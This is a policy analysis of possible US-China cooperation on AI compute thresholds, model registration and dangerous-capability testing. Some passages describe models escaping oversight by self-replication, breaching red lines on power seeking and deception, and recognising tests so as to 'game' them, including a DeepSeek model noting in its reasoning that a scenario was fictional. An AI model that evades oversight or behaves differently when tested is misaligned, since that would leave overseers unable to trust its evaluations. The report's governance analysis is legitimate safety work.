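American developers have much more computing power than Chinese developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited public estimates that American firms would produce at least twenty times as many AI chips as Chinese firms in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least fifty times as many in 2026. Huawei did not expect to match Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, until late 2027. Chinese companies can also buy or rent foreign chips, so the gap in usable computing power is smaller than the gap in production. It is still large enough to give Chinese companies a strong reason to train models with less compute.

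A shared threshold of $10^{26}$ might therefore apply to several American companies and few or no Chinese ones. Members of Congress would ask why American companies should have duties that their closest competitors don't. DeepSeek-V3 is also below the European threshold. A threshold of $10^{24}$ would include it, but also many models that nobody considers dangerous.

The Chinese government could see the same threshold as a cap on its companies, because the new duties would apply to a Chinese company just as it obtained enough chips to catch up. The government also has reasons to distrust compute thresholds themselves. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", the school of thought that produced the thresholds. American rules restricting investment in Chinese AI companies have also used a training-compute threshold.

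How much these objections matter depends on what the two sides would do with the number. There are at least four possibilities, and each asks more of them than the one before:

1. They could exchange experience of how to count compute, when to revise a figure and how developers try to stay below it.
2. They could agree on a common trigger, which each government would apply to its own developers under its own law.
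3. They could declare their compute to each other, by saying how many advanced chips they have and where, or how much a particular model took to train.
4. They could limit compute, by banning training runs above a certain size or halting new ones.

An exchange of experience would be useful and take little effort. Lawyers and engineers from the two countries could discuss whether a distilled model's compute total should include some of the compute used to train the model it learned from, or whether compute used to make training data should count. Each country would face these questions in writing a domestic rule, regardless of what the other did.

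Agreeing on a common threshold is harder, and the two countries might do better to agree on its purpose than on the figure. Each could set its own threshold at a level that covers its leading developers, and revise it as they grow. Americans could then be sure that the best Chinese models were covered, and Chinese companies would not face a threshold chosen to suit their American rivals. A second test based on capability, as in some of the Chinese drafts, would also help cover models that are strong for their size.

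Americans disagree about whether limits belong in the talks. Chris McGuire, an official in the Biden administration, has written that agreements should place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". MacCarthy and Schonander, who want talks without negotiation, quote this as an example of the arms-control approach to avoid. McGuire's wording also shows why a limit would be hard to negotiate, since a Chinese negotiator would immediately ask which side should accept the larger constraint.

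### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal for limits is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

*Executive summary*, an unofficial summary of Plan A by hardlyworking1, describes the main steps. Each country would publicly declare its computing infrastructure. The whole world would then stop training new models for a time, while existing models would probably keep running. After long negotiations, training would resume under a joint regime that requires frontier companies to disclose their algorithms and provide access to their models. Both countries would then work under a ceiling on capability and raise it at the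 same rate, according to *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), an account by a contributor to the plan.

Plan A stops new training only during the pause, and afterwards it mainly limits what models can do. *Additional research for Plan A* considers a variant that would mainly limit compute instead of algorithms, and suggests that this would be easier to enforce. The variant would also answer a criticism from Tom Davidson, who worries that Plan A lets both countries build up a large stock of chips. If the deal collapsed, they could quickly use those chips for the research it had restricted.

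An earlier proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the FLOP used in training and track chips to enforce the limit. The agreement could stay in place for decades, but by the paper's own account, nobody will implement it immediately.

Whether China would accept Plan A depends largely on how it reacts to being behind. The AI Futures Project expects China to welcome the deal, because the losing country gains from an enforced tie. Jay Kimmel, the former US diplomat who ran ChinaTalk's poll, disagrees. He thinks China may see such offers as a covert way to contain its rise, and that it is reluctant to provide the transparency that arms control needs. He notes that China appears to be building towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. The nuclear record is the better evidence for now,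 since it shows what China has done in a comparable position. It could be a poor guide if Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of AI itself, because an arms build-up would not reduce that danger.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how each government would see the other's compute, but not how the two would make decisions together. They would have to agree repeatedly on when to raise the ceiling. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises the arrangement for punishing a breach. In the scenario, China's new data centres are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia, so that each side could lose its compute if the deal failed. Friedman thinks this would encourage a government to seize or sabotage the other's centres first, perhaps because of a false alarm.

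Kokotajlo has since put less weight on an initial bargain. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he suggested that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. One measure he listed would make companies use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and leave 20 percent for research. Regulating American companies first avoids the problem of verification at the start, but the United States would lose ground if Chinese companies depend on American models less than he thinks.

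### How far could anyone check a declaration?

The location of chips is the easiest thing to check. Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they take up a lot of land and use as much electricity as a city, and chipmakers keep records of their customers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips in this way and then move them to licensed centres that each side could inspect. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate comes from people who favour the plan.

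Even if the estimate is right, it may not be good enough for a threshold. Suppose a country has a million chips of the kind described earlier and hides 1.5 percent of them. Those 15,000 chips could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in a little over six months. The AI Futures Project accepts this gap because it calculates that a hidden project of that relative size would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. A declaration could therefore be accurate enough for Plan A but still miss a model above the American threshold.

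Some of the chips that a Chinese company uses may also be outside China, and a declaration that covered only chips on national territory would miss them. The 2023 US executive order called for American cloud companies to report on foreign customers who trained AI on their machines. It also required owners of clusters capable of $10^{20}$ operations per second to report their size and location, which gives the United States some experience in designing a declaration, though only for domestic use.

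Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. The same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a ratio of roughly one part training to four parts use. The operator of a declared data centre could switch more of it to training with little change visible from outside. Developers can also spread some kinds of training over several sites.

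Inspectors would need monitoring equipment in the data centre or in the chips to see inside. According to the account in Astral Codex Ten, suitable technology should take one or two years to develop. American policy proposals suggest that much work remains. IFP, for example, recommends testbeds, prize competitions and building one fully verifiable data centre. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself and wanted to cheat, which is the case each government would worry about.

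Inspection also carries security risks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses the trade-off between transparency and security, and the difficulty of proving that something is not happening. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how a rival arranges its chips, or what its army uses them for. Chinese officials would also worry about disclosing a full list of China's chips, because it would help Washington enforce its export controls.

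Outsiders can partly check a declaration about a single model if the model is open-weight. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek-V3 can confirm $N$, the number of active parameters, but must take the company's word for $D$, the number of training tokens. Outsiders can confirm neither number for a closed model. Because Chinese companies tend to release their models' weights, their declarations would be somewhat easier to check than American ones.

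Friedman's smaller steps fit these limits better than a full declaration. They include reciprocal notification and managed access to declared civilian clusters. A government could begin by announcing very large training runs before they start, without listing every chip it owns. The other could check the announcements against what it already knows about data centres and electricity use. Both could keep their military sites out of the arrangement.

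## Could they compare how AI models are registered?

To announce very large training runs to each other, as Friedman suggests, the two governments would first have to learn about them from their own developers, for example through a registration requirement. China has run a national filing system for AI services since 2023, although for a different purpose. The United States had a federal reporting requirement for less than fifteen months, and New York will introduce a narrower requirement in January 2027.

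### Registration, licensing and China's filing

The Chinese procedure is hard to classify as either registration, in which a company only notifies the regulator, or licensing, in which it must wait for approval. Its name, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and English translations call it filing or registration. The main rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), where one article requires certain services to file and a separate one requires providers to obtain any permits needed under other laws. On paper, then, a company that files is only notifying the regulator.

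In practice, companies seem to need approval of the filing before they can launch. In February 2026, Beijing's city government announced that it had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to gmt8press (2026). A simple notification would not take that long or require that much help. A legal guide on Mondaq describes the security assessment that goes with the filing as a pivotal step in bringing a product to market. The regulator also gives some applications a "go-live number", which suggests it expects them to have one before launch.

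It is unclear how often filings don't go through. The regulator announces how many filings are completed, but not how many are refused or withdrawn, and a company whose filing has stalled has little reason to publicise it.

### How a Chinese provider files

Seven Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. One of them, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), regulates the internet and runs the filing system. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

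Among public services, only those "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" have to file. The Measures don't define the phrase. A chatbot that discusses current affairs with millions of people presumably qualifies, and a tool that only sharpens photographs presumably doesn't. A provider that does have to file goes through roughly these steps:

1. It carries out a security assessment and writes a report to submit with the filing. The standards committee TC260 specifies what to assess. Its document, translated as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, defines illegal and unhealthy content mainly by 29 types of risk.
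2. It files its algorithm with the CAC's central office, under rules first written for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a user sees next.
3. It files the service itself through the CAC's provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination of the two a "dual filing" requirement.
4. When the filing is complete, the CAC adds the service to a public list. The provider must then show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

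The CAC has a shorter process for an application that simply calls a model already on file. The application's provider registers with the local CAC office and receives a go-live number.

A provider also has to update its filing when the service changes. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), so at least one large American company has used this procedure.

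After launch, inspectors can ask a provider to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work. If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals at the end of 2025 as 748 and 435. Filed services grew by two thirds in those ten months, and local registrations more than doubled. The public list includes DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative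 AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), but most of the 1,245 services are probably far less advanced than frontier models.

### What American developers have to report

The 2023 US executive order required developers of models above its compute thresholds to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing training. They also had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the weights, and the results of adversarial tests. Siddiqui and colleagues regarded these requirements as similar to registration. The requirements ended with the order in January 2025.

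The Trump administration briefly considered going further than Biden had. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, as then speaking of a process in which future models would be released "after they've been proven safe". That would have been licensing, but the order Trump signed in June asks developers only for voluntary access before release. That month the government also used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The government can therefore restrict a model it knows about, but developers no longer have a general federal duty to report their models.

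Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. A House bill from June would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Senate negotiators want the federal government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That would be closer to licensing, except that a developer might be free to release a model unless the government objected in time. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, which are now the only binding American rules of this kind.

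California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report critical safety incidents to the state, according to KPMG (2026). Illinois also requires third-party evaluation, according to CSIS. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. But publishing a safety protocol is not the same as registering a model, even if a regulator can read the protocol.

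New York comes closest to a register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of its RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that developers will share the cost of administering the statements. The statements go to the Department of Financial Services, which has a reputation for aggressive enforcement on cybersecurity, according to Jones Walker. California gave oversight to its Office of Emergency Services instead.

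According to New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement must give the developer's business names and addresses and, if the company is privately held, list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. None of these items describes a model. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki. Over a full year that is $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of $500 million in annual revenue. Other violations of the act can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

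### Public opinion or computing power

| | China's generative AI filing | 2023 US executive order | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2023 | Rescinded in January 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What goes on record | A public service and its algorithm | A model | A company |
| Trigger | Possible influence on public opinion | Training compute, as a sign of risk to national security | Training compute and the developer's revenue |
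| Content | Security assessment report and details of the algorithm | Training plans, test results, and who holds and protects the weights | Names, addresses and main owners |
| Timing | In practice, before public launch | From the planning of a training run | Before a frontier model's development, deployment or operation in the state |
| Publicity | Public list, and a number shown on the product | Reports to the government only | Developers publish their safety protocols separately |
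| Consequence | Launch may have to wait, and regulators can suspend the service | No approval needed | No approval needed, but a daily penalty for not filing |

The two countries' requirements differ mainly in what triggers them. China built its filing system on earlier rules for online information, and the Interim Measures require generated content to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The American duties grew out of the fear that a very capable model could help someone attack the country.

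Suppose a company trains an enormous model, finds it is very good at breaking into computers, and uses it only in its own laboratories. In China the company would have nothing to file, because the public can't use the model. Under the 2023 order it would have had to report the training run in advance, and in New York it would at least have to identify itself. A start-up that puts a small political chatbot online would have to file in China, but its model would be far too small for any of the American rules to apply.

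The two systems do overlap for the best-known Chinese developers, which appear in the CAC's records because they offer chatbots to the public. The filing is less useful as a warning, because developers file when a service is nearly ready for launch. It probably misses some open-weight releases, because the Interim Measures cover services, including those that customers reach through a programming interface, and don't mention the release of a model's weights.

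### The Chinese draft laws

Two drafts from 2024 would have brought China's trigger closer to the American one, because both considered a model's compute or capability. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, legal experts from several institutions, including the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the scholars' draft. Under this draft, developers and providers of "critical" AI would assess its security risks at least once a year, or hire a third party to do so, and report to the authorities. Existing government agencies would enforce the law, with advice from a committee of experts in technology, law and ethics.

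The other draft, a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), would have set up a new regulator, the China Administration of AI, under a leading group of the Communist Party. A single regulator would have helped foreign governments, which now have to work out which of seven agencies to talk to.

Neither draft became law, and China still had no dedicated national AI law in November 2026, according to Caixin. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the government would review its experience of governing AI and speed up work on a comprehensive law. Wang also mentioned laws on data, compute and algorithms, but apparently as resources the industry needs, rather than to suggest anything like a compute threshold. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published another proposal in October.

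China's filing system will probably survive any comprehensive AI law. In July 2026 Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University argued for rules on specific sectors first and a comprehensive law later, in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They wanted China to improve algorithm registration and security assessments and, when appropriate, move them from administrative regulations into higher-level law. If legislators follow this advice, they will mainly give the present system more legal force, which wouldn't by itself change what triggers a filing.

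### What an exchange could cover

Comparing blank forms would be an easy place to start. The two sides could discuss why the CAC's filing form describes a service and New York's disclosure statement describes a company. They might agree on a few facts that any register should contain, such as a model's name and version, its developer and an emergency contact. These details would at least let officials confirm that they meant the same model if they later had to discuss a faulty one.

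Comparing definitions would take longer, but both sides would probably learn more from it. They could compare when a modified model counts as new, and who has to file if one company builds a product on another's model. China already addresses the second question with its two routes, and the 955 local registrations show how the shorter one works. According to CSIS, California and New York put their duties only on model developers. That leaves room for dispute if an American company heavily retrains a Chinese open-weight model and sells the result.

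The Chinese side has far more to offer on enforcement. It could explain how Beijing halved its waiting time, how officials decide whether a service can influence public opinion, and whether anyone uses the assessment reports after filing. Americans could describe their short experience of collecting reports under the 2023 order. The timing is also good, because New York's new office has the power to write rules for the RAISE Act and Chinese officials have promised to review their own experience before drafting a comprehensive law.

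The comparison would have to exclude the filings themselves. The Interim Measures forbid people who take part in assessments and inspections from leaking the state and commercial secrets they learn, so a Chinese official who handed over a provider's file could be breaking Chinese rules. American reports of the kind required in 2023 would be at least as sensitive, because a description of how a company protects its model's weights would help anyone trying to steal them.

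American participants may also hesitate. Opponents of regulation often fear that a simple duty to register will turn into a licence, and they can cite the Chinese filing as a good example. Others will object to treating a system that polices political content as a source of good practice. Neither objection rules out the exchange. An American lawyer can learn how the CAC handles updates to a filing without accepting its reasons for requiring one, and if officials did turn a notification into a requirement for approval, American legislators should want to know how that happened.

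Objections like these are easier to handle in unofficial talks. Siddiqui and colleagues named the existing Track II dialogue between Yale Law School and the law centre at CASS as a possible host. CASS had already produced one of the draft laws, so the Chinese side could draw on people who had thought about registration by compute or capability. American law professors can discuss a New York statute and a federal bill together, which would be awkward for federal officials who want to override the state's law.

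However, scholars know the text of the rules better than the daily practice, and in China much of what matters seems to happen between a company and its provincial office. The hosts would benefit from inviting lawyers who prepare the filings, including any who have done so for an American company.

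## Could they work together on testing models for danger?

Chinese providers attach a security assessment to their filings, and the 2023 US executive order required developers of the largest models to report the results of adversarial tests. The Chinese and US tests mostly measure different things, so specialists would have to work out what each score measures before they could compare any.

### What the tests measure

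A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could materially help someone cause large-scale harm. Testers give the model tasks from a dangerous field, such as breaking into a protected computer, and record how many it completes. To find the most it can do, they try to draw out its abilities with careful prompts or extra training. This process, called elicitation, can change the result a great deal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which significantly improved performance on many tasks.

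A content-safety test measures how a model behaves with its safeguards on. Testers send prompts that invite forbidden answers and count how often the model refuses or replies acceptably. A model can do well on such a test and still be dangerous, because it may be able to produce harmful information that it refuses to give. If the model is open-weight, users can train it to stop refusing without removing that ability.

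In a 2024 brief for IAPS, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams divide dangerous capabilities into two groups. Offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, help a person attack others. Evasive capabilities would help a model escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control.

For offensive capabilities, the most useful figure is usually the uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success:

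$$U = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

A risk assessment combines this with other information. Suppose that 10 percent of attackers would succeed using only the internet and 12 percent would succeed with the model's help, so $U = 0.02$. If 20 groups a year try and can get the model to help them, the model adds about $20 \times 0.02 = 0.4$ successful attacks a year. Releasing the model's weights leaves $U$ roughly unchanged but may raise the number of groups that get its help, because nobody can refuse them access.

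### American tests

The leading American developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities and describe the tests in technical reports. Some have also published frameworks for acting on the results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, requires stronger protection for a model that reaches a given level of capability.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the federal government's main public tester of AI models and has examined several Chinese ones. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The American models led on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that CAISI tested that newer model in April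 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could attack computers. They used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June.

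These evaluations partly assess the models as competitors. The DeepSeek comparison also covered cost and adoption. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST. These findings may be useful to customers but have little to do with danger, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether CAISI was assessing a risk or a competitor.

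The US government's most sensitive testing is not public. Trump's June 2026 order began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the process as voluntary, contested and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it.

### Chinese tests

Under TC260's basic requirements, a provider must test its service before launch and monitor it afterwards. The requirements mention that AI could write malware, but most of the risks they cover concern content. A separate national standard, which Siddiqui and colleagues also examined, calls for adversarial tests in a range of scenarios. The mildest involves attackers who see only a model's inputs and outputs, and the most severe involves attackers who fully control its internals, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. Chinese testers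 therefore already have a standard that covers attackers with this level of control, although it was written for AI systems in general.

CAICT uses other AI models to help run its benchmark. Tencent described a platform that automatically simulates attacks on its models. Baichuan published results on alignment and general capabilities but none on dangerous capabilities. This information comes from documents that Siddiqui and colleagues collected in April 2024.

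Chinese testing has broadened since then, though unevenly. In August 2024 CAC head Zhuang Rongwen promised standards for safety testing, but his examples of misuse were leaked personal data, fake information and intellectual property violations, according to *AI Safety in China #17*. Five months later TC260 published a draft list of possible standards that included loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks, *AI Safety in China* reported. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped write the 2025 framework for frontier developers, has gone furthest by building its own evaluations for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026).

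Clark's remark is encouraging because he works for a competitor and has no obvious reason to flatter a Chinese laboratory. But one laboratory's work is weak evidence of what others do, and most Chinese developers in Concordia AI's survey had published no results from risk evaluations.

### The case of hazardous chemicals

Hazardous chemicals show most clearly how the two approaches differ. Because CAICT filed them under illegal content, its testers had to judge whether an answer was forbidden. The 2023 US executive order was concerned with uplift, and also asked whether the same model would help defenders. A content test and an uplift test can give opposite results:

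| What the model does | Content-safety test | Uplift evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats dangerous facts that are in any encyclopedia | Fails | Little or no uplift |
| Solves a technical problem for an attacker who never mentions a weapon | Passes | Possibly large uplift |
| Refuses every dangerous request until someone removes its safety training | Passes | Depends on what it can do without the training |

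A content test is cheap and easy to repeat, so it suits a regulator who wants to keep thousands of public chatbots within the law. But it is a weak guide to what a determined attacker could get from a model. An uplift study gives a better indication, but it needs expert judges and often human volunteers, and its details can themselves be dangerous.

CAICT later renamed the category "bottom lines/red lines", which sounds closer to the American view, but the change is only in name if the test questions remain the same. As a useful first exercise, each side could explain how it decides that an answer about chemicals is a failure, without showing any questions.

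### How far cooperation could go

The two countries could agree on definitions, share methods, exchange results or run tests together, and each option would expose more than the one before. Bucknall and colleagues identified four ways cooperating on AI safety can hurt rivals: the work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or create an opening for sabotage. They compared four areas of research and judged that evaluations and shared infrastructure would be harder to cooperate on than verification methods and written protocols.

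Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, however, wants the two governments to begin with how to test models for extreme risks. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Singer mainly proposes that the governments exchange good practice, such as how to organise a red team (a group that tries to make a model misbehave), and Bucknall and colleagues would class much of that as a protocol. Singer and Siddiqui are also both co-authors with Bucknall, so the three works' recommendations are not independent.

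### Shared definitions

Scientists have already drafted some definitions. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings, brought researchers together in Beijing, where 24 experts signed a joint statement, according to *AI Safety in China #13*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits:

- **Replication:** no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
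- **Power seeking:** none should act to unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Weapons:** none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** none should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

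The limit on weapons is a written description of an uplift test. Chinese experts signed it one month before CAICT released the first results of its benchmark. Some senior Chinese specialists evidently accepted the American framing of the question, even though the benchmark did not use it.

Testing a model against the limits would require numerical thresholds for "substantially", "unduly" and "serious". The limit on cyberattacks also covers more than any single benchmark measures. ExploitBench, for example, gives the model a vulnerability to start from, so even a very high score wouldn't prove that the model could choose a target and complete a damaging attack on its own.

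The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This did not commit anyone to act, but Siddiqui and colleagues see such dialogues as evidence that the two governments could reach an initial consensus on which dangers to test for and where the critical thresholds lie.

Agreeing on definitions would reveal little, but Guest and Williams warn that if one side talks mainly about cyberattacks, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the first side's laboratories have just seen a jump in cyberattack capability. A fixed agenda that covers every category would reduce this problem.

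### Shared methods

The danger in sharing methods comes mostly from elicitation. Testers use elicitation techniques to bring out a model's full ability to attack computers so they can measure it, but attackers can use the same techniques. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even a plain scoring system can help a developer who wants a model to have a dangerous ability, because the developer can use it to measure progress.

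Guest and Williams would therefore share technical details only for evasive capabilities, because they think a rival has little use for a model that escapes its own control. For offensive capabilities, they would discuss only how evaluations are governed, including how much access an outside auditor needs. Singer similarly argues that neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised knowledge of fields such as biology that it feeds into them.

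The distinction between offensive and evasive capabilities was probably clearer in 2024 than it is now. To copy itself to another server, a model may first have to break into that server, so the two kinds of test overlap. Guest and Williams noted that methods for testing whether a model can replicate on its own might also help anyone build better AI agents. Agents have since become a major commercial product, which makes those methods more valuable to a competitor.

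General testing software is safer to share. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot run evaluations but contain no weapons secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues think high-level tools like these avoid most of the risk. If Chinese and American testers used the same software, they could rule out one reason for different scores.

Research on why tests fail may be the best subject for cooperation. A model that recognises a test can behave better than it would in normal use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Such awareness makes both countries' safety tests less reliable, and researchers can study it with harmless tasks. A solution would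 mainly help testers, although a developer could misuse detailed findings to train models that hide their awareness better.

### Shared results

Exchanging results would reveal how capable each side's models are. This does little harm for public models, and CAISI already publishes its findings on Chinese ones. It can test them without permission because they are open-weight, but Chinese institutes can't test closed American models in the same way. An exchange would therefore give China results it can't produce itself, while the United States would gain mostly from results on unreleased models.

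Those are the results each government would most want to protect. Guest and Williams write that a rival could use them to prepare for a known strength, attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it no longer has to guess. They also consider whether such leaks would speed up the race to build stronger AI, but the formal models they cite have conflicting results. A government may still choose to disclose some results, as states have sometimes done with weapons to calm a rival.

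How much detail the two sides share also matters. CAISI's published assessment of Kimi K3 shows how many ExploitBench tasks the model completed up to each milestone in building an attack, according to NIST. This helps defenders judge the threat, but it also shows Moonshot where its model gets stuck. For an unreleased model, the two sides could tell each other only whether it is above or below an agreed level.

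Laboratories have a scientific reason to pool results from less sensitive studies. By the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 200 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, which is a lot for one laboratory but manageable for several. Testers could use ordinary laboratory skills as a stand-in for dangerous ones, if every laboratory ran the same study.

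Trust is a harder problem. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Members who believe that are unlikely to accept a Chinese laboratory's word that a model is safe. Chinese officials also have reason for doubt, because CAISI has mixed questions of danger and competition.

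### Joint tests

Testing models together could help if neither side trusts the other's results, but it also carries the greatest risks. Bucknall and colleagues note that joint testers may need privileged access to the model and to the evaluation systems, and that either could be compromised. The American and British AI safety institutes have tested models together, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but their countries are close allies.

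An American developer would be very unlikely to give a Chinese team access to an unreleased model. In their July commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the official talks should not cover access to American models at all. Researchers have built early versions of secure environments that keep test data private. These might one day let a tester run secret questions on a secret model, but neither government is likely to rely on them soon.

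Testing an open-weight model would avoid most of these problems. American and Chinese institutes could each download it, run the same harmless tests separately and compare scores. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination rather than collaboration, because the two sides work in parallel. Comparing scores would show whether their methods give the same answer without either side handing over a model, and others could easily check the results. If the scores differed, the teams could look for the reason together before moving on to anything sensitive.

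The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated more than this during the Cold War. They worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, and in the early 1960s Washington shared basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the designs were simple enough to share without revealing sensitive weapons information. Sharing elicitation methods would often reveal sensitive information, but it might be possible to safely share a test of whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

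### Testing before release

In November 2026, Bessent and Abiri both raised the testing of models before release. Bessent proposed an exchange of good practice, which would leave each side free to ignore what it heard, while Abiri wanted to discuss what developers *must* do. Abiri wrote in Caixin that one idea, already adopted as policy in the United States, stands in the way. American policy does leave developers a good deal of freedom, since the June order relies on them to volunteer their models.

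Each country has part of what Abiri is asking for. China requires many providers to test their models before launch, but mainly for forbidden content. American companies test whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but no general federal law requires them to. The Chinese could explain how a regulator gets thousands of companies to test on time, and the Americans could explain how to test for these more dangerous capabilities.

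Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall them afterward. Chinese companies release more of these models, so they have more to gain from a good test beforehand. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep open-source policy out of the official talks too. Under their proposal, the two sides could discuss how to test an open-weight model, but not whether a bad result should stop its release.

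The signatories in Beijing wanted developers to bear the burden of showing convincingly that a model would not cross the red lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Tests alone can rarely show this. If a model gives no dangerous answer in $n$ independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 clean attempts, it could still be 1 percent, or 10,000 dangerous answers in a million similar requests. The estimate is less reliable against real attackers, who keep changing their approach until something works.

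Singer compares testing before release with crash tests for cars, but he notes that the comparison fails because developers update models after release and users discover new abilities in them. Any testing practice the two countries share would need a rule for when to test again. China's filing system already requires providers to report changes to a service, which would be a reasonable place to start.

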